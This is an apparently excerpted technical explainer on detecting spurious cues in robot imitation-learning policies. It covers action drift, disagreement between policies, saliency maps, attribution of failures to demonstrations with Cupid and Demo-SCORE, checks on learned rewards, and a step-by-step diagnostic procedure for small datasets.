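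A held-out score can predict success better if it counts only the errors that matter. In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured error only at critical moments such as grasps, which an AI model picked out from the video, and allowed for small differences in timing. Over 27 simulated policies, the rank correlation between error and success strengthened from −0.61 to −0.87.

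For the car that brakes when its brake light is on, scoring only the 20 frames of each stop would raise the error rate from 2% to 5%, and scoring only the first frame would raise it to 100%. But if the light had matched the expert's action in every recorded frame, no choice of those frames would expose the mistake.

### What the other tests need

| Test | What it needs | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
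|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop trials | A robot or simulator, and a way to score runs | That the policy fails | The reason, or a bad cue that happens to work during the trials |
| Changing one feature | A suspected cue and a way to change it | Whether the policy relies on that cue | Cues that nobody thought to change |
| Comparing policies that fit equally well | Several trained policies | Situations that the demonstrations leave open | A bad cue that all the policies share |
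| Saliency maps | Usually access to the network's internals | Candidate cues | Whether those cues affect the action |
| Tracing failures to demonstrations | The training data and some scored trials | Which demonstrations contributed | What those demonstrations have in common |

Of these tests, only closed-loop trials directly measure whether the policy does its job. Their main weakness is that ordinary trials may rarely separate the cue from the cause. Suppose a superstition makes a policy fail half the time in a situation that comes up in one trial in 20. Five ordinary trials have a 12% chance of showing such a failure, while five trials that deliberately set up the situation have a 97% chance.

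Success rates measured over a few trials are also imprecise. Cowling puts the uncertainty from ten trials at about 15 percentage points. That is roughly one standard error when the true rate is 50%, so a 95% range would extend about 30 points in each direction.

### Finding the cue, the object and the moment

A single success rate doesn't show where a policy goes wrong. Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters, When?*, trained a policy on 100 uncluttered demonstrations of putting an object into a container. They then added other objects and containers that resembled the right ones in colour, in shape or in neither, and split each trial into stages:

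$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{pick})\times P(\text{lift}\mid\text{pick})\times P(\text{place}\mid\text{pick, lift})$$

With three extra objects of the right colour, the policy picked up the correct object only 39% of the time. After a correct pick, it lifted the object 94% of the time and then placed it correctly 96% of the time. With two extra containers of the right shape, it picked up the correct object 97.5% of the time, but after lifting it, placed it correctly only 34% of the time.

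The policy had therefore learned the movements but applied them to the wrong things. It relied mainly on colour to find the object and on shape to find the container, and each cue mattered at a different moment. The demonstrations were uncluttered, so a rough cue was enough to find the target. Chavan and colleagues warn that the difference between colour and shape may be specific to the objects they used.

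Knowing the stage also helped them choose a remedy. On the harder task, with a mixture of distracting objects and containers, success was 14%. Pasting distractors into the training images raised it to 64%, and most of the remaining failures were failures to locate the container. A version that was also given pictures of the targets and trained to attend to the right one at each stage reached 88.5%. On a real arm, that version succeeded in 12 of 20 trials with distractors, while the original policy failed every time.

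### Changing one thing at a time

One can test many suspected cues without running the robot. D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Just More Demos*, made pairs of simulated images that showed the same moment with different lighting, table colours, cloths or stray objects. The correct action was the same for both images in each pair, so they measured how much the policy's action changed, which they call *action drift*:

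$$d=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\left\lVert N(a_t^{\text{changed}})-N(a_t^{\text{clean}})\right\rVert$$

T is the set of moments tested, a is the policy's action, and N puts movements of different joints on a common scale. On two tasks, the policies succeeded 96% and 90% of the time in clean scenes, but averaged 30% and 32% across 22 altered conditions. Conditions that caused more drift also caused more failures, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.95.

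Drift was also useful for choosing extra training data. On the first task, adding 20 short clips chosen for large and varied drift raised average success in the altered conditions to 96%, compared with 56% for 20 random clips. On the second task, average success was 76% with 30 chosen clips and 60% with 30 random ones. Large random sets did at least as well as the chosen ones, so choosing clips by drift mainly matters when only a few can be added.

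Low drift doesn't guarantee a good policy. A policy that always makes the same movement has no drift, so Liu and colleagues' score for PerturBot also includes changes that *should* alter the action. In Chavan and colleagues' work, the version trained with pasted distractors had internal features that hardly changed when distractors appeared, but it placed objects less reliably than the full version, whose features changed more but tracked the container's position better. D'urso and colleagues add that drift can miss hesitation and small errors that build up over a run. Large drift can also be harmless if the policy has switched to another movement that works.

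*NI-ACT* (2026) describes the opposite kind of test, in which the action should change. A simulated robot is meant to choose among three coloured cubes using a signal recorded from a person's brain. The demonstrations show the robot going to each cube once in every layout, so the scene alone predicts the target only a third of the time. The test keeps the scene the same but replaces the brain signal with one for a different direction. A robot controlled by the signal should then head for a different place, while one that relies on the scene should carry on as before.

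### Where equally good policies disagree

All the methods so far depend on somebody suspecting the right cue. Comparing several policies can suggest situations to test without a suspect. To decide which situations to ask the expert about, de Haan and colleagues score each situation X by

$$D(X)=\mathbb{E}_G\left[D_{KL}\big(\pi_G(X),\,\pi_{\text{mix}}(X)\big)\right]$$

where π_G is the policy that uses feature subset G, π_mix is the average of all the policies, and D_KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose a pedestrian steps out while the brake light is off. One policy gives braking a probability of 99% and the other gives it 1%, so the average is 50% and the disagreement is 0.64. If both policies say 99%, it is zero.

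Copies of the same network may also behave differently. Cowling trained four copies of one policy on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds. Their held-out errors differed by only about 1%, but in ten trials each, they started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10. He proposes showing each policy the opening frames, with the arm still at rest, and checking whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. Nobody has yet shown that this check predicts which copies will start moving.

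Copies can also agree on the same mistake. If the brake light is easier to learn than the pedestrian, every copy may rely on the light. Hiding different features from different copies, as de Haan and colleagues did, makes this less likely.

### What a saliency map shows

A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image that seem most important to a policy's action. Many maps use the network's attention weights, which control how much it draws on each part of the input. Chavan and colleagues treat such maps as correlational, because a network can draw on something that has little effect on its final choice. They therefore tested more directly a policy that received a small picture of the cup it should pick up. When they swapped in a picture of another cup, the robot took that other cup in 35–91% of trials, up from 0–1%.

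Maps based on interventions should be more trustworthy than maps based on attention. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) compares the two by adding noise to irrelevant parts of an image and measuring how similar the map stays. It reports a similarity of 0.995 for its intervention-based maps, 0.959 for attention-based maps and 0.999 for a third method, where 1 means no change. This test measures only stability, so a map that highlighted the same corner of every image would score 1 even if that corner were irrelevant.

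Even an accurate map of the inputs a policy responds to needs interpretation. A highlighted brake light could be the indicator on the car's own dashboard, which the policy should ignore, or a light on the car in front, which it should respond to.

### Which demonstrations caused the failure?

Once a policy has failed in trials, one can look for the demonstrations that led it astray. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, did this for the bookshelf robot from the first section. Its 120 demonstrations were divided as follows:

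| Background | Book on top | Correct pull | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | No | Horizontal | 60 |
| White | Yes | Vertical | 20 |
| Dark | Yes | Vertical | 40 |

A rule based only on the background would give the correct pull in 100 of these 120 demonstrations, or 83%. That helps explain why the robot succeeded only 44% of the time against a white background.

Their method, Cupid, scores each demonstration ξ by its estimated effect on success:

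$$\Psi(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right]$$

Here τ is a trial of H steps, and R is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The term Ψ_a estimates how much more likely the robot became to take action a′ in situation s′ because it learned the demonstrated action a in situation s. Cupid calculates this from the network's gradients, so it doesn't have to retrain the policy without each demonstration in turn. If a demonstration contributed equally to the robot's actions in each of 12 failed trials and five successful ones, its score would be proportional to 5 − 12 = −7, making it a candidate for removal.

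Using 25 trials, Cupid identified horizontal pulls against a white background as the harmful demonstrations. Removing many of them weakened the link between the background and the pull, and success rose from 11 of 25 trials to 21 of 25 (84%), an increase that is unlikely to be luck.

An earlier method, Demo-SCORE (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025, *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*), singled out the wrong feature. It trains a classifier to distinguish situations in successful trials from those in failed ones, then discards demonstrations that look too much like failures. The bookshelf robot tended to fail when a book lay on top, so the classifier apparently treated the stacked book as a sign of failure. But the demonstrations with a stacked book were the ones that showed the vertical pull. Discarding just the 20 of these filmed against white would have made the background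 perfectly predict the correct pull.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Demo-SCORE. Chen and colleagues built it to remove unreliable techniques, such as gripping a spoon by its edge, and it raised success by 15 to 35 percentage points in their experiments. They also compared trials from several stages of training to avoid misleading patterns, whereas Agia and colleagues used their own version with trials from only one stage. But more trials of the same kind might not solve the problem, because the stacked book really was associated with failure.

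Demo-SCORE also needs some successes to learn from. In another of Agia and colleagues' tasks, 80 demonstrations slid a bin under a shelf, and 40 picked it up and moved it first. The cloned robot always slid the bin. It failed every time after the researchers changed the bin's weight distribution, so Demo-SCORE had no successes to compare with the failures. Cupid could use the failures alone, and the retrained robot succeeded 84–88% of the time.

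Cupid doesn't identify the bad cue, so a person still has to look at the demonstrations and notice the white background. It also takes about as much computing as training the policy. The trials have to include the failure, too. If the researchers had tested the bookshelf robot only against a dark background with a book on top, the background would have led it to the correct pull.

### Checking an inferred reward

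When a learner infers a reward function, one can check the reward before letting a robot act on it. If the true reward is known, as in a simulator, the simplest check is to compare the two numerically. But different-looking rewards can lead to the same behaviour. One reward might give points only for delivering food, while another also gives a point for each centimetre the spoon moves towards the mouth and takes one away for each centimetre it moves back. More generally, one can add the change in any quantity Φ to a reward:

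$$r'(s,s')=r(s,s')+\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over a whole run, these additions sum to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start, so they add the same amount to all runs that start and end in the same situations. A fair comparison has to remove these additions and any differences in scale.

The result also depends on which situations one compares. For the feeding robot in Tien and colleagues' experiments, let x be the spoon's position in centimetres, with the mouth at 0 and positive values past it. Suppose the true reward is −|x| and the learned reward is x. The two are identical for positions from −10 to 0, so their correlation there is 1, but for positions spread evenly from −10 to 10 it is 0. Comparing rewards only in situations from the demonstrations can therefore miss the mistake, just as held-out prediction does.

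A stronger test is to train a policy on the learned reward and watch what it does, because training searches for high-scoring behaviour. If the policy behaves badly, the next step is to compare its score under the learned reward with that of a good run. If the bad run scores higher, the reward is wrong, as Tien and colleagues found in all three of their main tasks. If the good run scores higher, the training may have failed to find the best behaviour.

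When training such a policy is too expensive, a person can make up a few test runs, such as one that moves the spoon past the mouth, and check how the reward ranks them. This catches only mistakes that the person can imagine, whereas training a policy can reveal unexpected ones.

### Breaking the link between act and outcome

Psychologists who study conditioning test whether an act persists once it no longer affects the outcome. That test reveals little about a cloned policy, which usually doesn't learn from outcomes while it acts and would keep tapping the dashboard even if the tap did nothing.

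Two other tests can take its place. An engineer can block the act and see whether the task still succeeds, to find out whether the act is useless. To find out what triggers the act, the engineer can remove the apparent reason for it and see whether the policy still acts. Zhou and colleagues did this by taking away the bottle, and the robot still made grasping motions.

Skipping an act can also remove a useful delay, as with the cook whose rhyme timed the egg, so it is worth also testing a pause of the same length in place of the act.

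### A procedure for ten demonstrations and 20 trials

Suppose an engineer has ten demonstrations in which a robot chooses between two actions, and time for 20 trials. No experiment described here has tested a complete procedure for this case, but the results suggest the following order:

1. **List what varied.** For each demonstration, write down the action and every feature that might matter, such as the background, the lighting and the object's position. With 20 features that each behave like a coin toss, one would expect only 0.04 accidental matches across all ten demonstrations, so a perfect match probably means that the feature is a real cause or that the recording process paired them.
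2. **Break suspicious pairings.** If an irrelevant feature matches the action every time, replace at least two demonstrations with ones in which it points to the wrong action. This costs less than discovering the problem in trials.
3. **Train the policy.** Use prediction error to catch a failed training run, but not to choose between policies that have all learned the task.
4. **Edit the recorded images.** Change each suspected cue and measure the policy's response, then make some changes that should alter its action. Include the opening frames, to check that the robot would start. Train a few more policies with different features hidden, and look for situations where they disagree.
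5. **Spend ten trials on the strongest suspect.** In five, let the cue agree with the correct action, and in five let it disagree, keeping everything else the same and mixing the order. If the robot succeeds in all of the first five and none of the others, the chance of so large a difference by luck is below 1%. If it succeeds in all ten, it could still have a failure rate of up to about 45% when the cue disagrees, so this rules out only a strong reliance.
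6. **Record where each failure begins.** Note whether the robot never moved, chose the wrong object, lost its grip or went to the wrong place.
7. **Find the demonstrations responsible.** With only ten, the engineer can retrain the policy without each one in turn and see which removal changes the action in the situation that failed. Repeating this with another random seed helps to separate the effect of the demonstration from chance differences in training.
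8. **Record contrasting demonstrations and retrain.** Use five of the remaining trials to repeat the condition that failed, and the other five to test the next suspect with its cue pointing to the wrong action.
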